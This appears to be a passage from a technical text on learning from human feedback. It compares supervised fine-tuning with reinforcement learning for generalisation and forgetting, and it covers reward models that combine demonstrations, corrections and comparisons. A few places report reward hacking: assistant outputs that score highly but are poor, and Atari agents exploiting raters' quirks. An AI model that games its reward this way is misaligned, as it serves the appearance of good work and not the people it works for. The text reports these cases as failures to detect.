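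All of these methods therefore need a check that doesn't use the training reward. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) recommends testing the policy independently and looking for answers with unusually high scores but little other evidence of quality. For the writing assistant, a developer could regularly show people the highest-scoring emails, which would include "Not Thursday."

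## Do language models generalise better from demonstrations or from rewards?

Researchers can compare the two kinds of training by training one copy of a language model on example answers and another on rewards, then testing both on tasks unlike the training data. Many have concluded that training on examples, called supervised fine-tuning, makes a model repeat what it has seen, while training on rewards, called reinforcement learning, gives it skills that carry over to new tasks. Later experiments closed much of the gap between the two methods by changing only the example answers, which suggests that the choice between examples and rewards matters less than it first seemed.

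### Summaries and instructions

*Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues, 2023) reported an early comparison using human preferences. The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter model on the Reddit summaries and comparisons from Stiennon and colleagues' experiment, then tested it on Reddit posts and news articles, with GPT-4 as the judge. RLHF produced better summaries than SFT on both kinds of text. Both methods did worse on news, by similar amounts, so RLHF did not improve how well the skill transferred.

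The results were much the same for instruction-following models when the new instructions were fairly ordinary. When each instruction contained several steps that built on one another, the RLHF model's performance fell much less than the SFT model's. RLHF may therefore help most when the new situation is very different from training, although the evidence for this comes from a single set of instructions.

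The RLHF model's answers were also less varied. Its sixteen summaries of the same post were much more alike in wording and meaning than the SFT model's. A stronger KL penalty made the summaries worse and even less varied.

Some of the improvement didn't require reinforcement learning. Kirk and colleagues applied best-of-n sampling to the SFT model, with 16 summaries per post, and got better results than RLHF, though the same method did worse than RLHF on instructions. Like the InstructGPT study, theirs compares demonstrations alone with demonstrations followed by evaluations.

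### Cards and street directions

The best-known evidence that language models generalise better from rewards comes from Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025), in *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*. They trained an 11-billion-parameter model with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), then continued training one copy with SFT and another with reinforcement learning (RL), using the same amount of computation for each.

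In one task, the model must combine the numbers on four playing cards to make 24. Jacks, queens and kings all counted as 10 in training but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test, and the prompt always included the rule. In the other task, the model follows directions through city streets. In training it answered with compass directions such as "northeast", but in the test it had to answer with directions such as "left" or "slightly right". In two other tests, the rules stayed the same but the images changed.

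| Test | Before | After more SFT | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cards as text, new values | 11.5% | 3.4% | 15.0% |
| Cards as images, new values | 11.2% | 5.6% | 14.2% |
| Streets as text, new direction words | 80.8% | 1.3% | 91.8% |
| Streets as images, new direction words | 35.7% | 2.5% | 45.0% |
| Cards as images, red instead of black | 23.6% | 13.7% | 41.2% |
| Streets as images, other cities instead of New York | 16.7% | 11.1% | 77.8% |

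More supervised fine-tuning (SFT) made the model worse in all six tests, and reinforcement learning made it better. But the gains with new card values were small and depended on repeated attempts. A program checked each answer and returned a message, and the model could then try again. In the text version of the card game with new card values, reinforcement learning added 5.99 percentage points when the model had ten checks per problem, but only 0.48 points when it had one.

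Reinforcement learning also needed some SFT first. Without it, every run on the card game failed, because the original model's output was rambling and the program couldn't find an answer to reward. But after too much SFT, the model was fitted so closely to the old rule that reinforcement learning could not restore its performance under the new one.

Other researchers have found an advantage for reinforcement learning outside games. *Reasoning Before Translation* (2026) reports one in legal translation and cites a study of medical multiple-choice questions in which reinforcement learning beat SFT by 8 percentage points on unfamiliar data.

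### Keeping old skills

Training a model on a new task can damage its existing abilities. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) taught a 3-billion-parameter model mathematics, chemistry or the use of software tools, then retested it on unrelated abilities such as general knowledge and programming. They trained dozens of models with different settings and compared the best trade-offs between new and old skills under reinforcement learning and SFT. With reinforcement learning, scores on the old skills hardly changed as scores on the new tasks rose. SFT reached similar scores on the new tasks, but the models lost old skills, and in mathematics even small gains came with sharp losses.

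The amount of forgetting depended on how far training had moved the model, measured by the KL divergence on the new task. This divergence explained 96% of the variation in forgetting in a small image-recognition experiment and 71% in the language models.

Reinforcement learning tends to change a model less than SFT does because it strengthens answers the model already gives. Suppose an assistant messaging a plumber asks "Could we find another day?" in 40% of its drafts and "Can we rearrange?" in 10%, and forgets to ask in the other half. If either phrase earns the reward, the nearest policy that always earns it keeps the two in the same proportion, at 80% and 20%, and its KL divergence from the original is 0.69. If SFT uses examples from someone who always writes "Can we rearrange?", the policy also learns to ask every time, but it has to put all its probability on that phrase, and the divergence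 is 2.30.

Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, under simplifying assumptions, reinforcement learning ends at the nearest successful policy. SFT on the right examples can also end there. In the image experiment, they worked out which set of correct labels required the smallest change to the model, and SFT on those labels caused less forgetting than reinforcement learning did.

### Changing the demonstrations

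*Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (Lin, Sang and colleagues, 2025) repeated the card game and added Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto marked squares. The training prompts called the moves "up", "down", "left" and "right", while some test prompts renamed them, for example as the numbers 1 to 4. After SFT on correct moves, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model solved 98% of the puzzles with the original names and none with the new names.

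The model could still solve the puzzles, but it was ignoring the new names. When the prompt specified numbers and the scoring program accepted only the old words, the model succeeded 93% of the time. Every training prompt had listed the same four words, so the model had never needed to use that part of the prompt. The cloned car that braked only when its dashboard light was on had a similar problem.

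Lin and colleagues then gave the moves random names in each training prompt and replaced the bare answers in the data with worked reasoning.

| Training of the Qwen model | Familiar puzzles | Moves named 1 to 4 | Moves named with random symbols | Larger grid, two boxes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT, answers only | 98% | 0% | 0% | 19% |
| SFT, answers with varied prompts | 91% | 89% | 84% | 9% |
| SFT, reasoning | 100% | 80% | 22% | 28% |
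| SFT, reasoning with varied prompts | 100% | 98% | 100% | 40% |
| Short SFT, then reinforcement learning | 90% | 69% | 55% | 10% |

Training on varied prompts taught the model to handle new names but not harder puzzles, for which it needed examples of reasoning. With both changes, SFT beat reinforcement learning in every column of the puzzle results. SFT also did better on most versions of the card game, but when the game used five cards instead of four, a Llama model scored 37% after reinforcement learning and 23% after the best SFT.

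This is strong evidence that the earlier failure came largely from the data, but it doesn't show that demonstrations are better than rewards. Rewards had shaped the demonstrations, because the worked reasoning came from another model that had already trained on each task with reinforcement learning, and Lin and colleagues kept only its correct answers. Varied prompts might also have helped reinforcement learning, but the main results don't include that combination.

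The amount of data can be just as unequal. Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model on mathematics and tested it on 12 sets of questions from other areas. Reinforcement learning used eight attempts at each problem and raised the average score on these sets from 33.8 to 43.8. SFT did worse with one correct answer per problem, but came close when it received as many correct answers as reinforcement learning had produced, about 39,000. With about 98,000 incorrect attempts added, SFT matched reinforcement learning, perhaps because many wrong solutions contain correct steps. SFT did better than reinforcement learning when the data also mixed answers from two models. When a second model was trained, the best mixture only tied with reinforcement learning, scoring 42.6 against 42.5.

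The larger datasets contained more of the rarer ways to solve a problem, and models trained on them used those methods more often in the new areas. But some of the differences between the models' scores may have little to do with reasoning. On MMLU-Pro, a test whose questions mostly have ten options, the original model scored 9.2%, the reinforcement-learning model 45.7% and one SFT model 1.1%. Random guessing would score about 10%, so the SFT model was probably answering in a form that the scoring program could not read. This test accounts for about 3 of the 10 points that reinforcement learning added to the average score.

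### Whose answers does the model learn from?

Unlike SFT, reinforcement learning usually uses on-policy data, which the model being trained generates itself, so a comparison of the two methods varies the source of the data as well as the signal. The survey *Large Language Model Post-Training* (2026) classifies methods by the source of their data separately from the form of supervision. On-policy and off-policy data can each be paired with advice or evaluation, which gives four combinations.

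| | Off-policy: other people's or models' answers, or old ones | On-policy: the model's own current answers |
|---|---|---|
| **Advice** | SFT on answers from people or other models | On-policy distillation from a teacher model |
| **Evaluation** | DPO on an existing collection of comparisons | RLHF, or reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards |

SFT and reinforcement learning are in opposite corners of the table, so they differ in both source and signal. If the algorithm stays the same, a comparison within a row changes only the source, and a comparison within a column changes only the signal.

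Shenfeld and colleagues nearly filled in this table by training models on chemistry questions with four methods. Two were off-policy: ordinary SFT, and SimPO, a relative of DPO that learns to prefer correct answers to incorrect ones. The other two were on-policy. One was a standard form of reinforcement learning, which makes good answers more likely and bad ones less likely. The other sampled answers from the model, discarded the wrong ones and trained on the rest exactly as in SFT. The two on-policy methods preserved old skills about equally well, and both did better than the two off-policy methods. Learning from wrong answers made little difference, although another research group had thought it explained the advantage of reinforcement learning.

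Other researchers have kept the signal and the algorithm the same and varied the source of the demonstrations. Zhang, Dai and Peng (2025), in *The Best Instruction-Tuning Data are Those That Fit*, collected several models' answers to each problem and chose the one to which the learner assigned the highest probability. SFT on these answers beat SFT on the strongest model's answers by up to 13.8 percentage points. Hou and colleagues similarly found that answers from a copy of the learner trained with reinforcement learning were more useful for general reasoning than answers from a stronger 14-billion-parameter model. The best small dataset took 70% of its answers from the copy and 30% from the stronger model, so some variety also helped.

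| Comparison | Signal | Source | Algorithm | Result of the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chu and colleagues: SFT to reinforcement learning | Changes | Changes | Changes | Better generalisation |
| Shenfeld and colleagues: SFT to SimPO | Changes | Same | Changes | Similar forgetting |
| Shenfeld and colleagues: SimPO to reinforcement learning | Same | Changes | Changes | Less forgetting |
| Shenfeld and colleagues: SFT to training on the model's own correct answers | Changes | Changes | Same | Less forgetting |
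| Zhang and colleagues: strongest model's answers to best-fitting answers | Same | Partly changes | Same | Higher scores |
| Hou and colleagues: stronger model's answers to those of the learner's tuned copy | Same | Partly changes | Same | Better generalisation |

Only the last two comparisons come close to changing only one factor. They support the view that a model learns better from answers like its own, but neither is fully on-policy, because the current learner did not generate the answers. Answers to which the learner assigns high probability may also be simpler or clearer than the alternatives, which would itself help the model learn.

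Researchers would need to compare on-policy advice with on-policy evaluation on the same problems to isolate the effect of the type of signal. Hou and colleagues say that on-policy distillation causes less forgetting than ordinary SFT and uses fewer samples and less computation than reinforcement learning. This is evidence that advice itself does not cause SFT's failures. However, the teacher in distillation is a model that can give advice on every token, which would be too tedious for a person.

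Being on-policy is also a matter of degree. A model can generate a batch of answers and take many training steps on it before generating another, so by the end the batch comes from a slightly outdated policy. Wang and Chen (2026), in *Fine-Tuning on Self-Generated and Reward-Weighted Data*, note that this kind of training works for language models even when the models generate new answers infrequently.

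### Making demonstrations more like the model's own answers

If the source of the data explains much of the gap, developers could improve SFT by adapting the demonstrations to the model. *Finetuning with Sampling* (2026) uses sampling to make outside answers more on-policy, then trains on them with ordinary SFT.

In *Towards On-Policy SFT*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) change both the training and the data. Ordinary SFT is most affected by tokens that the model gives a low probability, including mistakes and odd turns of phrase. Their method reduces the influence of tokens that are unlikely given how certain the model was. A word with a probability of 2% is not unusual if the model gives 50 words that same probability, but is unusual if the model gives another word 98%, so it counts for less in the second case.

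They also have the model rewrite each example. Two copies of the model choose each token together, and only the first sees the reference answer. When the first copy is confident about the next token, it largely determines the choice, which helps keep the solution correct. Otherwise, the second copy has more influence, so the wording is closer to what the model would have written by itself. Together, the two changes beat DPO and SimPO on the same data. Those methods are off-policy, so the result doesn't show whether improved SFT can match on-policy reinforcement learning.

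Discounting surprising tokens is a drawback when those tokens are what the demonstration is meant to teach, as with some personal preferences. If a user always signs emails with a nickname the model would never choose, the model may be slow to learn it.

Measurements of individual tokens also fit the on-policy explanation. *Sparse but Critical* (2026), by the Qwen Pilot Team at Alibaba, compared a model's token probabilities before and after training. One form of reinforcement learning left the probabilities almost unchanged at more than 83% of positions in the model's answers, and a more tightly constrained form did so at more than 98%. SFT changed the probabilities at many more positions, throughout the answer. The few changes from reinforcement learning mattered a great deal, because the original model gradually recovered the gains in accuracy when it wrote the answers with a small fraction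 of tokens taken from the trained model.

These measurements can't confirm the explanation, because they again compare SFT with reinforcement learning, which differ in signal, source and algorithm. The algorithm has its own effect, since reinforcement learning changed even fewer positions when the team tightened the limit on how far each update could go but kept the signal and source the same.

### From correct answers to preferences

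Most of these experiments used rewards from a program that could check the answer. One such program checks whether four numbers make 24, and it is as accurate with new card values as with old ones. A reward model trained on people's comparisons lacks that advantage and can be over-optimised, so reinforcement learning from human evaluations may generalise less well than these results suggest. Kirk and colleagues used human comparisons, but found a clearly smaller drop in performance only on the hardest instructions.

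The puzzles were also unusual because the prompt stated the new rule. A user who has always asked for emails to tradespeople and now wants a letter of condolence may not say what should change. The assistant then has to infer it from earlier examples or ratings. Performance on card games is weak evidence of whether examples or ratings help more with this.

*Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026) points out that studies comparing SFT and reinforcement learning also differ in how they optimise the model, the quality of their data and the model's initial capability. Many measure whether the model keeps its old abilities, which is different from applying new ones elsewhere. A model could keep all its knowledge of chemistry and still fail to apply a newly learned skill to other kinds of task.

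A more relevant experiment would have the same people spend equal time correcting and comparing a writing assistant's current drafts. Researchers would train one copy of the assistant on the corrections and another on the comparisons, collecting new drafts from both as they improved. The same people would then judge how well each copy wrote a kind of letter that neither had practised.

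## How are demonstrations, corrections and comparisons combined in one reward model?

People can usually use more than one kind of signal to teach a robot or a language model. Someone might guide a robot arm through a task once, push it when it later goes wrong, and then say which of two attempts was better. A reward model can learn from all three signals because each implies that the person prefers one behaviour to another, as in reward-rational choice. The developer still has to decide how much to trust each signal and which to ask for next.

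### Demonstrations first, comparisons second

The most common order is demonstrations first, then comparisons, as when language-model developers follow SFT with RLHF. Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) tried this order on nine video games in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*. An expert game tester recorded a few rounds of each game, and the agent began by copying them. Training then followed Christiano and colleagues' method, with an annotator comparing 1.7-second clips of the agent's own play.

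Demonstrations helped most in games where points are hard to find. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, an agent that starts from random play hardly ever scores, so the annotator mostly compares equally poor clips, and the agent made no progress from comparisons alone. About 20 minutes of expert play got the agent to places where the clips differed, although it still scored only about a tenth as much as the expert. In *Q\*bert*, demonstrations with 1,100 comparisons beat 6,800 comparisons alone. Ibarz and colleagues assume 750 comparisons an hour, which makes this roughly three hours of human time compared with nine.

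Agents trained on demonstrations and only about 1,000 comparisons outperformed agents trained by imitation alone in seven of the nine games, and they outplayed the expert in *Pong* and *Enduro*.

In these experiments, the demonstrations mainly trained the policy. To train the reward model on them too, Ibarz and colleagues paired clips of the agent's early play with clips of the expert's and automatically labelled the expert's as better. This helped in the three games where points were hardest to find. It hurt in *Breakout* because the expert never used the best strategy, sending the ball behind the wall of bricks.

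In *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback*, Bıyık, Losey and colleagues (2020) used demonstrations to narrow down the reward function before asking any questions. In the warehouse example, the demonstration of route 2 already showed that the weight on hazards was at most 2, so the learner could start by comparing routes 1 and 3. A learner that started with comparisons might have used its first question to compare routes 2 and 3 and learned only that same limit.

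They prove that, for a fixed set of demonstrations, using the demonstrations first yields at least as much information on average as using them last. This is because a demonstration is equally informative whenever it arrives, but the learner can tailor later questions to what it has already learned. In simulations, the order made little difference, but including a demonstration helped a lot. One demonstration and 10 comparisons worked as well as 30 comparisons alone in a driving task, 35 in a moon-landing game and 20 with a robot arm.

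The proof doesn't show that giving another demonstration is the best use of a person's time. Good demonstrations are hard to produce for the simulated arm, and starting from three demonstrations worked worse there than starting from one. Fifteen people also trained a real arm in two ways: with five demonstrations, and with one demonstration plus 15 comparisons. They significantly preferred the combined method and the robot it produced. After five demonstrations, the arm sometimes didn't even reach for its goal, because the learner had overestimated how much the person wanted to avoid a nearby obstacle. People did not find the combined method significantly easier, perhaps because the program took about 45 seconds to prepare each comparison.

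### Turning a correction into comparisons

*Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (Mehta and Losey, 2022) added corrections by turning all feedback into comparisons. Suppose an arm is carrying a cup over a laptop and the person pushes it to one side. The method treats the person's path as preferred to the stretch the robot had planned. The reward model adds up the rewards along each path, and training uses the Bradley-Terry formula as for any other comparison.

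One comparison per push isn't much data, so the program generates more. It bends the person's path at random into smooth nearby paths and treats the original as better than each of them. It does the same with demonstrations. Comparisons that the person actually made go in unchanged, and training minimises the sum of the three penalties:

L = L(demonstrations) + L(corrections) + L(comparisons)

The generated comparisons need a stronger assumption than the push itself, because they count the person's path as better than the bent paths as well as the planned one. A person in a hurry may push the cup only just clear of the laptop, although they would like it further away. Their path is then still better than the planned one, but worse than some of the bent paths.

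Mehta and Losey first tested the method with 15 simulated people, who each gave a robot arm six pieces of feedback per task. Two demonstrations, two corrections and two comparisons led to significantly less regret than six of any one type or three each of any two. The mixture also did about as well as an earlier method that knew in advance which features mattered. Corrections alone worked better than demonstrations alone, but the robot updated its behaviour after every correction and received the demonstrations all at once. Part of the advantage may therefore come from getting feedback on the robot's latest behaviour.

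Fifteen people then taught a real robot arm, with five people on each of three tasks. Each person used four methods and gave each one six pieces of feedback. On one task, the combined method came significantly closer to the intended behaviour than all three alternatives. On each of the other two tasks, it came significantly closer than two of the three. People thought it had learned best, but didn't find it significantly easier to teach. The alternatives used different algorithms as well as different signals, so this study can't show how much combining the signals contributed. The simulation is better evidence of that because it compared versions of a single algorithm, but no people took part in it.

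### Learning from the moment of intervention

The timing of a correction also gives information about the robot's behaviour. In *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences*, Wang and Fitzgerald (2026) assume that if someone watches a robot for six seconds and then stops it, its behaviour was probably getting worse. They therefore treat each moment before the intervention as better than the next. Another version allows the behaviour to improve up to some peak before it declines. To learn from the correction itself, they compare the robot's original path with the corrected one, either as a whole or at 30 matched points.

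The data were 876 corrections from 120 people who had supervised an arm as it picked up and placed objects. One test measured how well the learned values identified the person's goal, and the other how well they predicted the time left before the person stepped in. These are the average errors from the runs that Wang and Fitzgerald used to choose the settings:

| Source of the comparisons | Error about the goal (KL divergence) | Error about the time left |
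|---|---|---|
| Corrected path against planned path, as wholes | 0.70 | 1.12 seconds |
| Corrected path against planned path, at 30 points | 0.07 | 1.18 seconds |
| Steady decline before the intervention | 0.16 | 0.94 seconds |
| Peak and then decline before the intervention | 0.24 | 1.11 seconds |

The way people corrected the robot revealed more about their goal, while the timing of their corrections revealed more about their next intervention. A model that combined the 30 points with the steady decline did well on both tests, including with people whose corrections it had not trained on, but it was not significantly better than the best single source on either. Combining them requires no extra work from the person, however, because one correction supplies both kinds of comparison.

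Wang and Fitzgerald didn't use the learned values to control a robot, so we don't know whether they would lead to better behaviour. When a person stops the robot also depends on whether they are paying attention. If they look away while the robot makes a mistake and stop it ten seconds later, the learner may rate the mistake as better than what followed.

### Moving the laptop instead of the arm

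When a person pulls a robot's arm away from a laptop, the arm also moves away from the edge of the table, changes posture and takes a longer path, and any of these could be the reason for the correction. *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning* (Ngui, McBeth and Amato, 2026) proposes replaying the same robot motion while the person moves objects around a virtual scene until the motion becomes acceptable. Since the motion stays the same, only the moved object can explain the improvement. Editing the scene can also add variation that the existing examples lack, such as a route without stairs when every other route includes them, which a learner needs to find out whether people mind stairs.

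In one test, the robot had to avoid a laptop but not the cup beside it. When Ngui and colleagues moved the robot, all four models learned to avoid the area where the laptop and cup had been, rather than the laptop itself. When the researchers moved the laptop instead, one model, whose inputs included the position of the robot's hand relative to each object, came close to the right answer. Two models that had to infer these positions avoided too wide an area, and an older method couldn't connect these changes to the laptop at all.

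The researchers made all the edits themselves and knew what the models had to learn. An ordinary user might tidy away the cup along with the laptop, which would bring back the ambiguity. The researchers plan a user study of how people choose between correcting the robot and correcting the scene.

### Six signals in simulation

Metz and colleagues made the broadest comparison of signals in *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*. They used ten simulated environments: six in which a body has to walk, run or swim, one with a robot arm, and three with cars. For each signal, a program produced 10,000 pieces of feedback, mostly on stretches of behaviour up to 50 steps long.

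| Signal | What the program supplied |
|---|---|
| Rating | A score from 1 to 10 based on the true reward |
| Comparison | Which of two stretches had the higher true reward |
| Demonstration | A stretch by an expert policy, treated as better than random behaviour |
| Correction | An expert's stretch from the same starting point, treated as better than the original |
| Description | The average true reward for a group of similar situations and actions |
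| Comparison of descriptions | Which of two such groups had the higher average |

Researchers trained a separate reward model on each signal, then trained a policy on each reward model. The two kinds of description usually led to the best policies, but demonstrations did better in the swimming task. In some environments, including swimming, the policies from every signal did much worse than those trained on the true reward function.

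I would discount the success of descriptions because the program could look up the exact average reward for thousands of combinations of joint angles and forces, which no person could do. Using 10,000 examples of every signal also doesn't account for some signals taking longer to give than others.

When Metz and colleagues added errors to the feedback, reward models trained on ratings and comparisons lost more accuracy (correlation with the true reward) than those trained on descriptions or demonstrations. The models trained on demonstrations, however, had been less accurate to begin with. Moderate errors sometimes even improved the final policy, especially with corrections, perhaps because the errors kept the reward model from overfitting to near-ties.

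A reward model's accuracy was also a poor guide to the quality of the final policy. In a task with a four-legged body, accurate reward models led to poor policies. Tien and colleagues had already seen robot policies fail with reward models that passed their tests. But in a task with a humanoid, less accurate reward models produced policies nearly as good as the experts.

Metz and colleagues then combined the signals by averaging the predictions of all six reward models. In HalfCheetah, a running task, the average matched the best single signal. In Walker2d, a walking task, it did no better than a typical single signal and sometimes did worse. Giving more weight to the more confident reward models did not fix this.

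Leaving out a signal can help. In earlier trials on HalfCheetah with a simpler method, every pair of signals that excluded corrections did better than either signal alone. Corrections were the weakest signal in those trials but the best single signal in Mehta and Losey's simulation, so developers can't safely assume that a ranking of signals from one set-up will hold in another.

### Choosing which signal to ask for

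A learner that knows roughly how people make mistakes can estimate how informative a question will be before asking it. The expected information gain is

uncertainty about the answer − uncertainty that would remain if the learner knew the person's reward function

The second term removes questions that the person can't answer reliably. Bıyık and colleagues give the example of a car that has narrowed its owner's preferred merging speed to between 20 and 30 miles an hour. Asking whether 24.9 or 25.1 is better splits the range in half, but nobody can feel the difference, so the answer would be close to random. An older method that left out the second term gave its top score to a choice between two identical trajectories. In tests with people, the questions chosen by information gain were significantly easier to answer.

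Bıyık and colleagues subtract a penalty for asking each question from its expected information gain, and stop when the penalty exceeds the gain for every question. A learner choosing between types of signal can instead divide each signal's expected gain by the time it takes. Suppose four reward functions are equally likely and each makes a different route best. A demonstration takes 20 seconds and shows the best route 95% of the time. A comparison takes 10 seconds, divides the four reward functions into two pairs, and correctly indicates which pair contains the true one 95% of the time.

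| Signal | Information | Information per minute |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstration, right 95% of the time | 1.63 bits | 4.9 bits |
| Comparison, right 95% of the time | 0.71 bits | 4.3 bits |
| Demonstration, right 60% of the time | 0.40 bits | 1.2 bits |

On these assumptions, the learner should ask for a demonstration. But if the controls are awkward and the person shows the best route only 60% of the time, a comparison would be more than three times as informative per minute. A learner that still assumes 95% reliability will ask for the less informative signal. It will also be 95% sure of a conclusion that has only a 60% chance of being right, and may stop asking too soon. This helps explain why, in Ghosal and colleagues' experiment, estimating people's reliability made the clearest difference when the learner could choose which signal to request.

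### When a second signal does harm

Demonstrations and comparisons can conflict when people want a robot to act differently from how they act themselves. Bıyık and colleagues cite research suggesting that people prefer a self-driving car to drive more timidly than they do. A single reward model trained on both signals may learn a compromise between the faster driving people demonstrate and the slower driving they choose in comparisons. In that case the comparisons should get more weight, because they show how people want the car to drive.

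A weak demonstrator can also hold the learner back. In *Enduro*, a racing game, the expert averaged 641 points, while an agent trained on comparisons alone reached about 1,600. Adding the expert's demonstrations lowered the agent's score. When Ibarz and colleagues gradually reduced how strongly the agent was trained to imitate the expert, its score rose in *Enduro* but fell in *Montezuma's Revenge*, because there it still needed the expert's help.

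Signals can agree and still mislead a robot if its reward model is missing a feature. A robot with no feature for noise may conclude that a person dislikes hazards when they demonstrate a quiet route, and again when they choose that route in a comparison. If each signal alone makes this explanation nine times as likely as the alternative, a learner that treats the signals as independent will multiply the odds to 81 to 1. The odds should stay near 9 to 1, because both inferences contain the same mistake.

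The weights on the signals are often little more than guesses. For most of their experiments, Bıyık and colleagues set the rationality coefficient β to 0.02 for demonstrations, while their formula for comparisons is equivalent to a β of 1. A trajectory worth 5 points more than another is then only 1.1 times as likely to be demonstrated, but 148 times as likely to win a comparison. In Mehta and Losey's method, the weight of a demonstration depends on how many bent paths the program generates from it, even though all of these paths reflect a single human judgement.

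Metz and colleagues based their weights on how closely several versions of each reward model agreed. Disagreement can reveal a lack of data, but if a person makes the same mistake consistently, the versions will agree and the mistake will get a high weight.

Simulated feedback is a poor test of such problems, because a program makes only the kinds of error that researchers build into it. Programs provided all the feedback in Metz and colleagues' study and most of the comparisons in Ibarz and colleagues' study. When human contractors made the comparisons instead, the agents did clearly worse in three of the nine games and better in only one. The contractors mislabelled 5% to 10% of pairs, and they also had their own ideas about good play. In *Pong* and *Breakout*, they cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring, so the agent sometimes let the ball go past to get an easy hit after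 the restart. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, they marked the agent down for dying, which doesn't reduce the score, and it learned to do very little.

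## Can edits and written criticism advise and evaluate at once?

Most methods for combining signals ask people for each signal separately. A user who fixes a draft or writes a complaint about it gives several signals at once, usually without meaning to teach, although a complaint leaves the rewriting to the assistant.

### One edit, three training signals

Misra and colleagues record each edit as a request x, the assistant's draft y and the user's version y′. They describe three ways to train a policy on a log of such edits:

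- As an example to imitate. SFT maximises the average of log π(y′ | x) and ignores the draft.
- As a comparison. DPO treats y′ as the preferred answer and y as the rejected one.
- As a cost. The cost c is the number of words the user inserted, deleted or replaced. A cost model f learns to predict it by minimising the average of (f(x, y) − c)². Reinforcement learning then looks for a policy whose drafts have a low predicted cost, with the usual KL penalty.

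The three methods treat an unedited draft differently. SFT trains the policy to write it again, and the cost model learns that its cost was zero. The draft gives DPO no training signal, because the preferred and rejected texts are identical and their terms cancel.

The size of an edit also depends on how much the user types, which may not match how much the change matters. Correcting "Tuesday" to "Thursday" changes one word, while making a chatty email formal might change twenty, even if the wrong day would have caused more trouble. A user who finds a draft hopeless may close it and phone the recipient instead, in which case the draft is logged as having no edits.

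### What the guarantees assume

To prove anything about these methods, Misra and colleagues need an assumption about how people edit. They use a balance equation:

q(y′ | x, y) / q(y | x, y′) = π\*(y′ | x) / π\*(y | x)

Here q(y′ | x, y) is the probability that the user changes draft y into y′, and π\* is the policy that best balances a low editing cost against the KL penalty. If π\* writes draft A three times as often as draft B, users must be three times as likely to change B into A as to change A into B. Edits then follow the Bradley-Terry formula, which justifies using DPO even though a person wrote one of the two answers.

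They also assume that, whatever the draft, the user has a probability of at least γ of turning it into the best possible answer. The distance between the edited texts and π\* is then at most 1 − γ times the distance between the drafts and π\*, which is at most 30% of the original distance when γ = 0.7 and at most 90% when γ = 0.1.

SFT copies the edited texts, so its guarantee includes the remaining distance no matter how many edits the developer collects. The guarantees for DPO and learning from costs don't include this distance. But DPO needs far more data if the logged comparisons contain little information about the answers a better policy would give. Learning from costs needs the least data when the cost follows a simple rule and the original assistant already writes good answers fairly often.

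### Thorough editors and partial ones

The experiments used language models instead of people. A 32-billion-parameter Qwen model acted as the user, editing emails and summaries to fit a hidden list of preferences that depended on the type of source article. "Strong" users edited the text to meet every preference on the list, and "weak" users edited it to meet a random subset. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model acted as the assistant. It trained on 10,000 email edits or 20,000 summary edits, then handled 200 new requests from a strong user. Misra and colleagues didn't test the cost method because it was too hard to implement.

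The results are the average number of words changed per word of the assistant's draft, so lower is better.

| Training method | Summaries, strong editors | Summaries, weak editors | Emails, strong editors | Emails, weak editors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| SFT | 0.54 | 0.93 | 0.42 | 0.45 |
| DPO | 1.08 | 0.83 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| SFT and DPO objectives added together | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.49 |
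| Choosing among the three policies during use | 0.28 | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.37 |

SFT did worse when edits were partial, as the theory predicts. Its summaries needed far fewer changes than the untrained assistant's after it learned from strong editors, but hardly fewer after it learned from weak ones. DPO did better than SFT with weak editors on both tasks. With strong editors on summaries, though, DPO did worse than no training, which the theory doesn't predict. Its summaries tended to repeat themselves until they reached the length limit, and they scored worse even though Misra and colleagues cut off the repetitions before scoring.

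The last row comes from an algorithm that keeps all three trained policies and decides which one should answer each request. It picks the policy with the lowest value of

average cost so far − α √(log t / N)

where t is the number of the current request, N is how often that policy has answered, and α sets how much the algorithm explores. Suppose α is 0.5 and request 36 arrives. The SFT policy has answered 30 requests at an average cost of 0.40, and the DPO policy has answered 5 at 0.55. The values are 0.40 − 0.17 = 0.23 and 0.55 − 0.42 = 0.13, so DPO gets the request, because five attempts are too few to rule it out.

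Choosing during use was not the best method in any column. Its advantage is in the worst case, where its reported gap from the best method was 0.159, compared with 0.161 for the added objectives. That difference is much smaller than the variation between runs. With a different model playing the user at test time, the gaps were 0.086 and 0.096. The algorithm therefore offers some protection against a bad result when a developer doesn't know how thoroughly users edit, but it produces some bad drafts while it explores. Two hundred emails could also be several months of one person's correspondence.

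### Learning from the next message

Chatbot users seldom edit an answer and instead write another message, which often contains a judgment of the answer. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) sorts negative replies into four kinds: pointing out a mistake and correcting it, pointing out a mistake without correcting it, asking for clarification, and rephrasing the request. Only the first clearly contains advice about the answer, and a rephrased request may not mention the answer at all.

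Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, use such replies without sorting them. They rely on the fact that a language model can often fix its answer once it has read the complaint. Their method puts the user's reply into the original prompt, labelled as a future message, and has the same model rescore the answer it already gave. For each token in that answer, the training signal is

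A = log π(token | request, reply, earlier tokens) − log π(token | request, earlier tokens)

In their example, a user asks whether water is wet and wants only YES or NO. The model answers "YES, water is wet", and the user replies, "I said YES or NO only." Suppose the probabilities change as follows:

| Token | Probability before the reply | Probability after the reply | A |
|---|---|---|---|
| YES | 80% | 90% | +0.12 |
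| the comma | 60% | 3% | −3.00 |
| water | 50% | 40% | −0.22 |

Training makes "YES" slightly more probable and the comma much less probable. Since the probabilities at each position must add up to 1, stopping after "YES" becomes more probable. The user's complaint was general and never mentioned the comma, but the model located the error and so turned the complaint into a separate evaluation of every token.

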